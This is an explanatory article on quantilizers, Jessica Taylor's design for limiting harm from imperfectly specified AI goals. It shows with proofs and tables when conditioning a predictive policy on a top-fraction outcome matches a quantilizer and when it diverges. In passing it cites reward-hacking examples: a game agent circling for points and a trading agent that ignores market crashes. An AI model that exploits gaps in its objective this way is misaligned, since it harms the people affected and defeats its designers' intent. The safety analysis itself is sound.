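# When Conditioning a Policy on a Top-Fraction Outcome Gives a Quantilizer

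## Quantilizers and policies conditioned on outcomes

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent. It draws an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of what some trusted source, such as a competent person, might do. This differs from a conventional agent, which looks for the action that scores highest on its goal. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2015 as a way to get useful work out of a powerful system whose designers have described its goal imperfectly.

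A separate line of work builds agents from models that learn from records of past behavior which action tends to come next. To use such a model as an agent, an operator specifies that the attempt will end well, and the system carries out whatever action the model then predicts. If "well" means "among the best 5 percent of results", this procedure closely resembles a quantilizer, and people have described it as one. Sometimes that description is exactly right, but in other conditions the two procedures favor different actions. The difference matters because Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do, and that limit does not automatically apply to a system that only resembles one.

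The question also matters in practice because quantilizers have no standard training recipe. A proponent of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of the research organization Forethought's newsletter, called how to train one an open problem. But training a model to predict actions is routine, so if conditioning such a model on a stipulated outcome yields a quantilizer, much of the recipe already exists.

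### The q-quantilizer

Designers usually specify an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The function nearly always leaves something out, and an agent that maximizes it tends to find the omission. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a learning agent in the boat-racing game Coastrunners that circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. The abstract of Taylor's paper, included in MIRI's November 2015 announcement *New paper*, gives a more worrying example, in which an agent is meant to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

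An older remedy was to let the agent satisfice, meaning that it accepts any plan that clears a fixed bar. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that if a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible. The system would accept this plan because it easily clears the bar, and a bar on the score doesn't limit how strange the plan may be.

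Taylor's design limits strangeness directly with a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability γ(a) to each available action a. The standard example of γ(a) is the probability that a human would take that action. Each action also has an expected utility U(a), the average score over its possible outcomes. The design also uses a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1.

To find the q-quantilizer's probabilities, rank the actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest and go down the list, adding up their base probabilities until the running total reaches q. Call the expected utility at that point t, the threshold. The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), where

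- Q(a) = γ(a)/q if U(a) is above t;
- Q(a) = whatever probability is left over, if a is the action at the threshold;
- Q(a) = 0 if a comes further down the list.

Several actions may tie at the threshold. Carey, following Taylor, allows any ordering among them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Expected utility is the same under both methods, and the two theorems below hold in both cases.

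Some invented numbers for the stock-market agent show the definition at work with q = 0.1.

| Action | Base probability γ(a) | Expected utility U(a) | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the market | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Bet with borrowed money | 0.029 | 12 | 0.29 |
| Pick individual shares | 0.120 | 8 | 0.70 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.450 | 5 | 0 |
| Keep the cash | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

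The top two actions have a combined base probability of 0.03, which is below 0.1, so the quantilizer takes each of them ten times as often as the human would. Adding the next action, picking shares, brings the total past 0.1, so picking shares gets the remaining 0.70 of the quantilizer's probability. The quantilizer raises expected utility from about 3.7 under the base distribution to about 10.1, without manipulating the market every time as a maximizer would.

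When the fraction q is 1, the quantilizer imitates γ exactly. As q shrinks toward 0, the probability concentrates on the best action, and in this table the quantilizer is certain to manipulate at any q of 0.001 or less. At every q, it takes only actions in the support of γ, the set of actions with a base probability above zero. It therefore never takes an action the human would never take, however high that action's expected utility.

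### The bound on hidden cost

Suppose the utility function omits some harm, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the expected amount of that harm from action a. The designers do not know c. They know only that the expected harm under the base distribution, the sum of γ(a)·c(a) over all actions, is some tolerably small number k.

Taylor's guarantee follows from one property of the quantilizer, the density bound: for every action, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Above the threshold the two sides are equal, and below it Q(a) is zero. At the threshold, the base probability of the action there, together with everything ranked above it, comes to at least q by construction, so the leftover share cannot exceed γ(a)/q. Now multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

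Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)·c(a)/q = k/q.

If the base distribution γ has an expected hidden cost of 0.01, then a quantilizer with q = 0.05 has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. As MIRI summarizes the bound, a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times as costly as relying on γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as costly.

The bound can hold with equality. Suppose market manipulation in the table causes a crash with a hidden cost of 500, and the other actions are harmless. The human's expected hidden cost is then 0.5 and the quantilizer's is 5, the full factor of ten. After subtracting the hidden cost, the human nets about 3.2, the quantilizer nets about 5.1, and the maximizer loses 400. But a quantilizer that optimizes harder, with q = 0.03, loses about 1.7 on average. The theorem caps the expected hidden cost at every q, but a designer who doesn't know c can't use it to choose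 q. According to Carey's companion post *When to use quantilization* (2019), if hidden costs are never negative, plain imitation is the best choice for many utility functions, and quantilizing is worthwhile only where some fairly common actions do much better than the average one.

The proof relies on the assumption that c is never negative. Without it, the average k could be small only because large unrecorded benefits cancel large harms, and selecting the top fraction could keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey worked out how much this weakens the guarantee. If hidden benefits are at most b, then c(a) + b is never negative, and applying the same argument to c + b gives an upper limit of k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.01, q = 0.05 and b = 1, the limit rises from 0.2 to 19.2. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee for any q below 1. If hidden harms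 have no upper limit either, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

So the bound suits tasks in which the main fear is an unrecorded harm, especially one that people rarely cause in ordinary conduct. MIRI's example is an agent that must reduce cancer rates and could do so by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If a human would choose such a plan once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it at most once in ten thousand. The same bound applies to an old worry about satisficers, that one might meet its target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer can do that too, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

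### Why the top fraction is the best choice

Many policies satisfy the density bound, including imitating γ and drawing from the worst fraction q. Taylor also shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all the policies that satisfy it.

Take any rival policy p with p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and consider the sum over all actions of

(Q(a) − p(a))·(U(a) − t).

No term in the sum is negative. Where U(a) is above t, the quantilizer already has the largest probability that the bound permits, so both factors are at least zero. Where U(a) is below t, Q(a) is zero and both factors are at most zero, so their product is at least zero. Where U(a) equals t, the term is zero. The sum is therefore at least zero. Since the probabilities in Q and in p both add up to 1, the parts that contain t cancel, and the sum equals the expected utility of the quantilizer minus the expected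 utility of p. The expected utility of p is therefore no higher than the quantilizer's.

The density bound is justified as a constraint because it is equivalent to a worst-case guarantee. For a fixed policy p, suppose an adversary can choose any nonnegative hidden cost whose expected value under γ is at most k. The adversary maximizes the expected cost under p by putting all the cost on the action whose probability p has raised most relative to γ. The expected cost is then k times the largest ratio p(a)/γ(a), which is at most k/q exactly when p obeys the density bound. Quantilizing therefore gives the most expected utility for any chosen limit on worst-case expected cost. *When to use quantilization* credits Vanessa Kosoy with observing that varying q traces out the whole frontier between expected utility and this limit.

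This reasoning counts against some designs that sound just as cautious, such as an agent that maximizes utility minus a penalty for unusual actions. Carey points out that such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action, so the adversary can put all the cost there. If that action has a base probability of one in a million, the guaranteed limit on cost is a million times k. Randomness protects the quantilizer by spreading its choices over actions with a total base probability of at least q, and the adversary's budget is too small to give all of them a high cost.

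Neither theorem provides a good base distribution γ, and Taylor and colleagues call finding one the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution must be safe to sample from, but a random draw from its top 1% must also be likely to solve the task. An engineer might write down such a distribution for a simple task, but one for anything that resembles human work has to come from data.

### Conditioning a predictive policy on an outcome

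Taylor's paper suggested learning the base distribution from human actions, and the comparison with predictive models grew from that suggestion. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argued that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, one that produces new examples resembling its training data. Jermyn uses a language model with a prompt in which a good person is about to describe how they will accomplish a task. The system draws several answers and returns the best, although Jermyn doubted that the gain would justify the risk and expense.

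Drawing n answers from γ and keeping the best is closely related to quantilizing. The chance that a given action a appears among the n draws is at most n·γ(a), so the method satisfies the density bound with q = 1/n. By the optimality theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/n has an expected utility at least as high. Both methods need many draws. An agent that quantilizes by sampling from γ and discarding actions below the top fraction q uses about 1/q samples for each action it takes.

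A model trained on outcomes as well as actions offers a shortcut to building a quantilizer. Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) uses the example of a decision transformer, a sequence model of the same general type as those behind chatbots, applied to the Atari game Breakout. It is trained on recorded human games, with the screens, moves and rewards encoded as one sequence. Without a specified score, the model continues a game as a typical human would. When a high score is entered as the reward, it continues the game as a high-scoring human would. Marks describes three ways to specify that score and calls one of them, which uses a percentile of previously observed rewards, "an implementation of a quantilizer". In a comment under Jermyn's post, Marks says that reward labels make building a quantilizer trivial, since one can simply condition on a reward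 in the top 5%.

Marks did not attach a proof to the remark, and to see what a proof requires it helps to write down what conditioning does. A predictive policy is a model that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the situation so far. Assume for now that it has learned the base distribution perfectly, so that its unconditioned probabilities are γ(a). Let E be an event that concerns the outcome, such as "the final score is at least 300", and let P(E|a) be the probability of E once action a has happened. The probability that a occurs and E follows is γ(a)·P(E|a). The overall probability of E, written P(E), is the sum of these products over all actions. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule:

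P(a|E) = γ(a)·P(E|a)/P(E).

Outcome conditioning means drawing the next action from P(a|E).

Suppose a chess player opens with a gambit in 10% of games, wins 60% of those, and wins 40% of games overall. The player then used the gambit in 0.10 × 0.60/0.40 = 15% of the games they won. Discarding the records of all the games the player did not win and counting the openings in the rest gives the same figure. Conditioning on an outcome applies this kind of filter to the model's predictions. A policy conditioned on winning therefore plays the gambit 1.5 times as often as the player does, and it still plays the other openings because the player won games with those too.

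The comparison with a quantilizer requires E to be the event that the outcome scores at or above a cut-off. When the cut-off is set so that P(E) = q under the base distribution, conditioning on E is top-q conditioning. The quantilizer multiplies γ(a) by 1/q for actions above its threshold and by zero for actions below it, while top-q conditioning multiplies γ(a) by P(E|a)/q, where P(E|a) can be anything from 0 to 1. A quantilizer also ranks an action by its average result, while conditioning depends only on the action's chance of reaching the cut-off. An action with a mediocre average and an occasional spectacular success can therefore do badly under a quantilizer and well under top-q conditioning.

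### What "equivalent" means here

Two procedures are equivalent in a given situation if they assign the same probability to every action, even if they compute those probabilities differently. Taylor's quantilizer, taken literally, computes an expected utility for each action, sorts the actions by utility and draws from the top of the list. A conditioned predictive policy might have no representation of utility, only learned associations between scores and moves, or it might run an elaborate internal search.

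The definition is deliberately weak, so even a printed table of the right probabilities, with a fair way of drawing from it, would count as a quantilizer. It is sufficient for the two theorems because they depend only on action probabilities. The cost bound uses only Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and the optimality theorem compares expected utilities, which depend only on how often the agent takes each action. Both results therefore hold for anything with the quantilizer's action probabilities, given the same γ, q and assumption about hidden costs.

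Equivalence therefore has to be checked situation by situation. A policy may match the quantilizer on every Breakout screen in its training data but differ from it on a screen that no human player ever reached. Agreement in familiar cases is no evidence that the two systems work the same way internally, so it gives little reason to expect agreement in unfamiliar ones.

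## The proof of equivalence when outcomes are certain

Top-q conditioning and the quantilizer agree if P(E|a), an action's chance of reaching the cut-off, is 1 for the actions above the threshold and 0 for the rest. This happens when each action has only one possible outcome. For example, a plan that always scores 4 either always reaches the cut-off or never does.

### One decision

Suppose every action a leads to a single outcome, so that its expected utility U(a) is simply the score it gets. Let β be the cut-off and let E be the event that the score is at least β. Then P(E|a) = 1 if U(a) ≥ β, and P(E|a) = 0 otherwise. P(E) is therefore the total base probability of the actions that score β or more. Choose β so that this total equals q. Bayes' rule then gives:

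- P(a|E) = γ(a)/q if U(a) ≥ β;
- P(a|E) = 0 otherwise.

A quantilizer working down its ranking reaches a running total of q just as it includes the last action that scores β or more. It gives each action up to that point probability γ(a)/q and every later action probability zero. The conditioned policy assigns the same probabilities, so Taylor's two theorems apply to it unchanged. Kolb gives essentially this argument in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp.

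Take five plans, numbered by their utility.

| Plan (and its utility) | Base probability | 0.1-quantilizer | Conditioned on "at least 4" | 0.05-quantilizer | Conditioned on "at least 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Plans 4 and 5 have a combined base probability of exactly 0.1. At q = 0.1, conditioning and quantilizing both make each of these plans ten times as likely, and expected utility rises from 2.02 to 4.2. The conditioning event has to be "at least 4" because conditioning on exactly 4 would always select plan 4.

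### When the cut falls inside an action

At q = 0.05, the equivalence fails because the cutoff falls partway through plan 4. Plan 5 accounts for only 0.02 of the required 0.05, and adding all of plan 4 brings the total to 0.1.

The quantilizer's rule for leftover probability covers this case. Carey defines the threshold as the lowest score M for which the base distribution exceeds M with probability at most q, which here is 4. Plan 5 gets 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and plan 4, at the threshold, gets the other 0.6. (At q = 0.1 this definition puts M at 3, but the remainder for plan 3 is then zero, so the probabilities still match the table.)

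No cut-off on the score can produce the quantilizer's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Conditioning preserves the base distribution's proportions among the plans it keeps, so if it keeps both plan 4 and plan 5, plan 4 stays four times as likely as plan 5. The quantilizer makes it only one and a half times as likely. With these five plans, P(E) can only be 0.02, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Kolb calls conditioning on a cut-off a "slightly restrictive" version of quantilization, and this limit on the available fractions is one such restriction.

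A random tie-break removes this problem. Let E occur if the plan scores 5, or if it scores 4 and a biased coin lands heads, where the chance of heads is 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. Then P(E) = 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.05, and plan 4 has a conditional probability of 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, as required. In general, the chance of heads is q minus the total base probability of the actions above the threshold, divided by the total base probability of the actions at the threshold. Someone running a trained model can get the same result by varying the request. Asking for "at least 4" three times out of four, and for "at least 5" the rest of the time, gives plan 4 a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

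If several actions share the threshold score, the coin divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If plan 4 were split into two plans with base probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03, they would share the 0.6 in a ratio of 5 to 3. Under Carey's arbitrary ordering, whichever plan came first would get all of it.

An operator who skips the tie-break has to round, and the lower cut-off is safer. Conditioning on "at least 4" gives a 0.1-quantilizer, which is a little less useful than the intended 0.05-quantilizer (expected utility 4.2 against 4.4) but has a tighter limit on hidden cost. The higher cut-off gives a 0.02-quantilizer, which always picks plan 5, 50 times as often as the base distribution does.

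The gap is usually too small to matter with a fine-grained score, such as points in a long video game, but it can be large with a coarse one. If the record shows only wins and other results, no cut-off picks out the top 5% of games for the chess player who wins 40% of them. The smallest fraction any cut-off can select is all the wins, which gives q = 0.4.

Some learning algorithms also work poorly with an event that jumps from 0 to 1. Kolb suggests replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve and gradually shrinking its width α during training. The result is a quantilizer only in the limit as α approaches 0. For the five plans, a logistic curve centered on 3.5 with α = 0.5 leaves 48% of the probability on plans 1 to 3, which a 0.1-quantilizer would never choose. With α = 0.1, about 1% remains on those plans.

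### The cut-off has to come from the base distribution

The proof sets β so that the base distribution reaches it with probability q. An operator therefore can't pick any score and call it the top tenth. Suppose novices rather than experts had supplied the base distribution, and they choose plan 4 with probability 0.008 and plan 5 with probability 0.002. The same request for "at least 4" is now a top-1% event. The conditioned policy is then a 0.01-quantilizer, and its hidden cost can be 100 times the novices' own instead of 10 times.

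Measuring the top fraction by number of options instead of by probability leads to a similar mistake. Plan 5 alone is the best fifth of the five plans, but it has only 2% of the probability in the base distribution, so selecting it uses q = 0.02, not q = 0.2.

The issue becomes harder when the model keeps training on its own attempts, as in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Marks thinks that a fixed target reward makes such an agent look a lot like a satisficer, and prefers a percentile that moves up as the observed rewards improve. But a moving percentile keeps the agent a quantilizer only relative to its own recent behavior, and the fractions multiply when measured against the people it first learned from. If a model trained purely on its own top tenth and then selected the top tenth of the result, its actions would come from the top hundredth of the original distribution,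 and the limit on the cost ratio would be 100. Conditioning a second time on the original cut-off would change nothing, because every attempt would already clear it. So if the designers trust only the original demonstrators, they have to compute the percentile from the demonstrators' scores.

In practice, someone has to estimate the cut-off from a sample. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a short introductory post, says that today one would train a policy that seems safe, sample from it to find the score at the chosen percentile, and reject any action that scores lower.

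The estimate adds error, which is easy to calculate if no two scores tie. Suppose the cut-off is the tenth-highest of 100 trial scores. The fraction of the base distribution above it varies from one set of 100 trials to the next and averages about 0.099. The cost bound depends on the reciprocal of this fraction, which averages 100/9, or about 11.1, instead of 10. Using the hundredth-highest of 1,000 scores lowers the average to 10.1. Using the highest score as the cut-off is a bad idea at any sample size, because the average reciprocal is then infinite.

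### Drawing until the event occurs

The commenter's last step is rejection sampling, the simplest way to condition on an event. It draws an action from the base distribution, checks its score, keeps the action if E occurs, and otherwise discards it and draws again. For an action a that clears the cut-off, the chance that it is the first one kept, on draw n, is (1 − q)^(n−1)·γ(a). Summing over all n gives γ(a)/q, which is exactly the probability the quantilizer assigns to a. The method requires only the ability to sample actions and score each one before carrying it out, so it can be used without knowing the values of γ(a).

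Let m be the average number of draws. There is always one draw, and with probability 1 − q the process starts over, so m = 1 + (1 − q)·m, which gives m = 1/q. At q = 0.1 the average is ten draws, and at q = 0.001 it is a thousand. Individual runs vary a lot. At q = 0.1, 35% of runs are still without success after ten draws, and about 1% after 44.

Drawing a fixed batch of actions avoids the open-ended wait. Another commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* mentions choosing at random from the top fraction of a batch, and recalls that this approximation has good guarantees but not how good. The cost bound holds exactly. Suppose we draw N actions and pick one at random from the best k. The argument for keeping the single best draw still applies, except that each appearance of an action now has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the density bound holds with q = k/N. For example, choosing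 from the best 10 of 100 draws has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution. The approximation can make the chosen action less useful, but it doesn't weaken this bound.

Jermyn complained in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this sampling gains very little. Selection is usually measured in bits, where one bit means keeping the better half. Keeping the top tenth gives 3.3 bits and takes ten draws, while keeping the top thousandth gives about ten bits and takes a thousand. Each further bit doubles the number of draws, and Jermyn expected that the computing power would be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

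One reply to Jermyn's post suggested training a student model on the filtered data, which moves the work of filtering from use to training. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which is mainly about what this kind of training optimizes, explains that this works because the policy that best predicts the next action in successful records is the conditioned policy. A perfectly trained student therefore needs one draw where rejection sampling needs 1/q. Filtering still discards most of the data, and at q = 0.001 a million records leave only a thousand to learn from.

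### Several steps

Most agents act many times before anyone can score the result. Let h be the history, meaning all the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far, and let γ(a|h) be the base distribution's probability of action a given h. In a deterministic environment, h and a determine the next observation and reward. Given a starting point, a complete list of actions therefore determines the trajectory τ and its return, the total reward.

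If we treat each complete list of actions as a single action, the proof above shows that conditioning the base distribution over trajectories on E gives every trajectory in the top fraction a probability of γ(τ)/q. But a predictive policy picks one action at a time and observes the result before picking the next, so we still have to show that these separate choices produce the same distribution over trajectories.

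At each history, Bayes' rule gives

P(a|h,E) = γ(a|h)·P(E|h,a)/P(E|h).

Russo derives the same formula for success conditioning in general. Here P(E|h) is the chance of ending in the top fraction if all the remaining actions are drawn from the base distribution, and P(E|h,a) is that chance after action a. So the conditioned policy multiplies each action's base probability by the factor by which that action changes the chance of success.

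To get the probability of a whole trajectory, multiply over all T steps. The base probabilities multiply to γ(τ), which leaves the product of the factors:

[P(E|h₁,a₁)/P(E|h₁)] × [P(E|h₂,a₂)/P(E|h₂)] × … × [P(E|h_T,a_T)/P(E|h_T)].

Because the environment is deterministic, taking a₁ at h₁ always leads to h₂. So P(E|h₁,a₁) equals P(E|h₂), and the product telescopes, with each fraction's numerator cancelling the next one's denominator. This leaves the last numerator, which is 1 if the trajectory succeeded and 0 if it failed, divided by the first denominator, P(E|h₁) = q. A successful trajectory therefore has probability γ(τ)/q and a failed one has probability zero, so step-by-step conditioning samples exactly from the top fraction of whole trajectories.

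A toy text generator illustrates the cancellation. It writes three digits one at a time, the base distribution picks each digit uniformly from 0 to 9, and the score is the sum of the digits. Of the 1,000 possible sequences, 84 sum to at least 21, so conditioning on that event gives q = 0.084 and should make each of those sequences 1/0.084 ≈ 11.9 times as likely.

| Sequence | Chance of success at the start | After one digit | After two | After three | Factors at the three steps | Product |
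|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 3 | 0.084 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.33, 2.5, 1.43 | 11.9 |
| 3, 9, 9 | 0.084 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12, 10, 10 | 11.9 |

A sequence that opens with a 3 reaches the top fraction only if two 9s follow, so the policy opens with a 3 about eight times less often than the base distribution does. When it does open with a 3, it always writes two 9s next. Both sequences end up with the same probability, 1/84.

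The factor at a single late step can exceed 1/q, but only after earlier choices that the policy made correspondingly rarer. The probability of any partial trajectory is its base probability times P(E|h)/q, where h is the history so far, so it is never more than 1/q times the base probability. The cost bound therefore covers harm done partway through an episode as well as at the end.

The cancellation depends on a few details of the setup. One, as Kolb notes, is that the policy must remember past rewards, because the cut-off applies to the total. After 9, 9 the generator needs a 3 or better, and after 3, 9 it needs a 9. A policy given only the number of digits left to write could not distinguish these cases.

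The value of q also depends on the starting point. If many tasks share one cut-off, 30% of base attempts might clear it on an easy task and 1% on a hard one. The remaining denominator is the chance of success from that particular start, so the policy is a 0.3-quantilizer on the easy task and a 0.01-quantilizer on the hard one. An operator who wants q = 0.1 throughout needs a separate cut-off for each task. Russo states that with deterministic transitions, the situations found in successful records occur just as often when the conditioned policy acts. This also requires a common start, because easy tasks are overrepresented in successful records and conditioning the policy doesn't change which tasks it is given.

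The telescoping trick also works for weights other than cut-offs. An appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a policy that weights each trajectory by an exponential function of its reward, and reports Ben Edelman's observation that one can sample from this policy step by step by estimating the expected weight after each action. Marks wasn't sure that a generative model could produce this estimate on its own. For a cut-off, the weight is 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of success, which is the kind of thing a model trained on labeled outcomes already predicts.

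### Quantilizing each step separately

Quantilizing each decision separately is a much weaker safeguard than quantilizing over complete sequences. If the digit generator ranks the ten digits at each step by the expected final sum and chooses from the best tenth, it always chooses 9, so it writes 9, 9, 9 every time. The base distribution writes that sequence once in 1,000 attempts, and a 0.1-quantilizer over complete sequences writes it once in 100. If that sequence were the one disastrous output, quantilizing each step would therefore raise the probability of disaster from 0.001 to 1, while quantilizing over complete sequences would raise it only to 0.01.

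The density ratio for each decision is at most 1/q, but the ratios multiply, so over T steps the probability of a trajectory can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. For q = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rather than 10 over three steps, and ten billion over ten steps.

Some harms don't compound like this. Suppose a trading agent quantilizes each day separately, each day's harm depends only on that day's trades, and no day's trades affect the next day's options. Then each day's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human trader's, and so is the total. The total can exceed that bound when harm requires a combination of trades across days. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* uses days of stock trading to warn that correlations between episodes can multiply. If a scheme works only when the trader makes the same one-in-ten trade on three successive days, a human who chooses independently each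 day would complete it once in 1,000 tries, while an agent that quantilizes daily might complete it every time.

One could compensate by loosening each of the three steps to q = 0.464, which brings the overall limit back to 10, since 0.464 cubed is 0.1. But this loosens every step equally, even though some may matter more than others. In the digit example it reaches an average sum of 21.5, while the 0.1-quantilizer over whole sequences, with a random tie-break at 20, reaches 22.1. Taylor's optimality theorem guarantees that the whole-trajectory version is never worse, because in a deterministic environment some policy can carry out any given distribution over complete action sequences. Carey's formalism avoids the step-by-step problem by treating an entire policy as the "action" and the return of the whole episode as its utility.

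A conditioned policy can produce the same compounding if the operator resets the target during the episode. The proof needs one event E, fixed at the start. If the operator asks again after each digit for the best tenth of the outcomes still reachable, the event changes at every step and the factors no longer cancel. The generator then writes 9, 9, 9 in about 13% of attempts instead of 1%. A model that reapplies a standing instruction of "top 10%" at every step would behave this way.

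### Text generation

The assumption of certainty holds in practice when a language model writes a reply. In Russo's formulation, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The model's choice of token is random, but that randomness is part of the policy, and each choice leads to only one possible next state. Success is a property of the finished text, such as a correct answer or a good rating from a person.

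If a fixed program scores complete replies to a given prompt, and a model conditions each token on the reply scoring in the top tenth of what the base model would have written, the replies come from an exact 0.1-quantilizer, up to ties. No reply of any length becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base model. Quantilizing token by token gives a far weaker bound for long replies. Even with a very mild q = 0.9 per token, a 500-token reply can become about 10²³ times as likely.

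The environment stops being deterministic when anything other than the model writes into the text. If the model sends a search query and reads the results, or asks the user a question and waits for the answer, its next state depends on more than its own token. A human rating can also make the outcome random at the end, since the same reply may please one reader and annoy another. Then P(E|a) lies strictly between 0 and 1, even for a single finished reply.

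## Chance in a single decision

When outcomes are uncertain, the action with the best average score may not be the one most likely to reach the cut-off. The quantilizer and top-q conditioning can then make opposite choices, even if the model has learned the base distribution perfectly.

### A gamble and a sure payment

Suppose action A yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 10. Action B always yields 50. The base distribution assigns each action probability 0.5, so its expected utility is 30.

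Under the base distribution, 5% of attempts yield 100, 50% yield 50 and 45% yield nothing. The top 5% of outcomes (event E) are the 100s, which all come from A, so P(A|E) = 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1 by Bayes' rule. A policy conditioned on E therefore always picks A. It averages only 10, because the environment draws a new outcome after the choice and A yields nothing nine times out of ten. A 0.05-quantilizer ranks actions by expected yield, so B comes first. Since B's base probability exceeds 0.05, the quantilizer always picks B and gets 50.

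*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* calls conditioning on a percentile of past rewards an implementation of a quantilizer. In this case, that conditioning picks the opposite action and does worse than plain imitation. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a decision transformer that sometimes plays a losing slot machine for the same reason.

The size of the disagreement depends on q. The table uses the random tie-break from the previous section wherever the cut falls among equal scores.

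| Fraction q | Conditioned policy: probability of A | Conditioned policy: average payoff | q-quantilizer: probability of A | q-quantilizer: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 46.4 | 0.09 | 46.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 42 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

At q = 0.55 the event is "at least 50", and the two policies are identical. As q shrinks further, jackpots make up more of the top outcomes. At q = 0.1 jackpots are half of the top outcomes, so conditioning reproduces the base distribution, and at smaller q it does worse than the base distribution. Lowering q can therefore reduce a conditioned policy's expected utility, although it never reduces a quantilizer's.

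This reversal happens because A's payoff varies and B's doesn't. If luck adds the same spread of noise to every action's score, a better action always has at least as good a chance of reaching the cut-off, so conditioning shifts probability toward better actions, as the quantilizer does, but less strongly. If the actions' expected utilities are normally distributed under the base distribution and luck adds independent normal noise, conditioning achieves a fixed share of the quantilizer's improvement. That share is the square root of the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from the choice of action. It is 71% when luck accounts for half the variance and 32% when luck accounts for nine tenths.

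### The exact requirement

Compare the conditioned policy's γ(a)·P(E|a)/q with the quantilizer's γ(a)/q above the threshold t and zero below. For actions that the base distribution sometimes takes, the two agree exactly when

- P(E|a) = 1 for every action with U(a) above t;
- P(E|a) = 0 for every action with U(a) below t.

If only one action is at the threshold, it may have any chance of reaching the cut-off. The conditioned policy's probabilities and the quantilizer's each add up to 1, so if they match for every other action, they match for this one too. If several actions tie at the threshold, their chances of reaching the cut-off determine how they divide the leftover probability. This division may differ from the one a particular tie-breaking rule would give, but it changes neither the expected utility nor the density bound.

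So every possible outcome of an action above the threshold must reach the cut-off, and no outcome of an action below the threshold can reach it. Outcomes can still vary within those limits. For example, if the scores of the five plans from the previous section vary by up to 0.4 either way from their original values of 1 to 5, plan 4 scores at least 3.6 and plan 3 at most 3.4. Conditioning on a score of at least 3.5 therefore still gives the exact 0.1-quantilizer.

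A cut-off of 4 also gives a quantilizer, because the noise in plan 4's score replaces the tie-breaking coin. If plan 4 reaches 4 half the time, P(E) = 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.06. The conditioned policy then picks plan 4 with probability 0.04/0.06 ≈ 0.67 and plan 5 with probability 0.33, as a 0.06-quantilizer would.

The conditioned policy stops matching the quantilizer when two plans with different averages can each score above or below the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly within 0.6 of each plan's average, plan 3 reaches 3.5 about 8% of the time and plan 4 misses it equally often. P(E) is then 0.11, and the conditioned policy picks plan 3 with probability 0.15, compared with 0.09 for a 0.11-quantilizer. So a small violation of the requirement doesn't necessarily matter much. The A/B example is extreme because all the top outcomes come from the worse action.

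The A/B table also shows that having only one action straddle the cut-off isn't enough to put the actions in the right order. A is the only action that straddles the cut-off, whether it is set at 50 or 100. At 50, B lies above the cut-off, so the order matches B's higher average. At 100, B lies below it, so A wrongly ranks above B.

### The cost bound survives, but optimality does not

P(E|a) is a probability and can't exceed 1, so

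P(a|E) = γ(a)·P(E|a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q.

This is the density bound, and it holds however random the outcomes are. Taylor's cost bound of k/q then follows as before, provided hidden costs are never negative.

The bound also covers harm that depends on the gamble's outcome. An action has the same outcome probabilities whether the agent or the human chooses it, so no combination of action and outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Suppose each failure of A does some unrecorded damage. The human causes this damage in 45% of attempts. The policy conditioned on the top 5% causes it in 90%, which is twice as often and within the factor of 20 that the bound allows.

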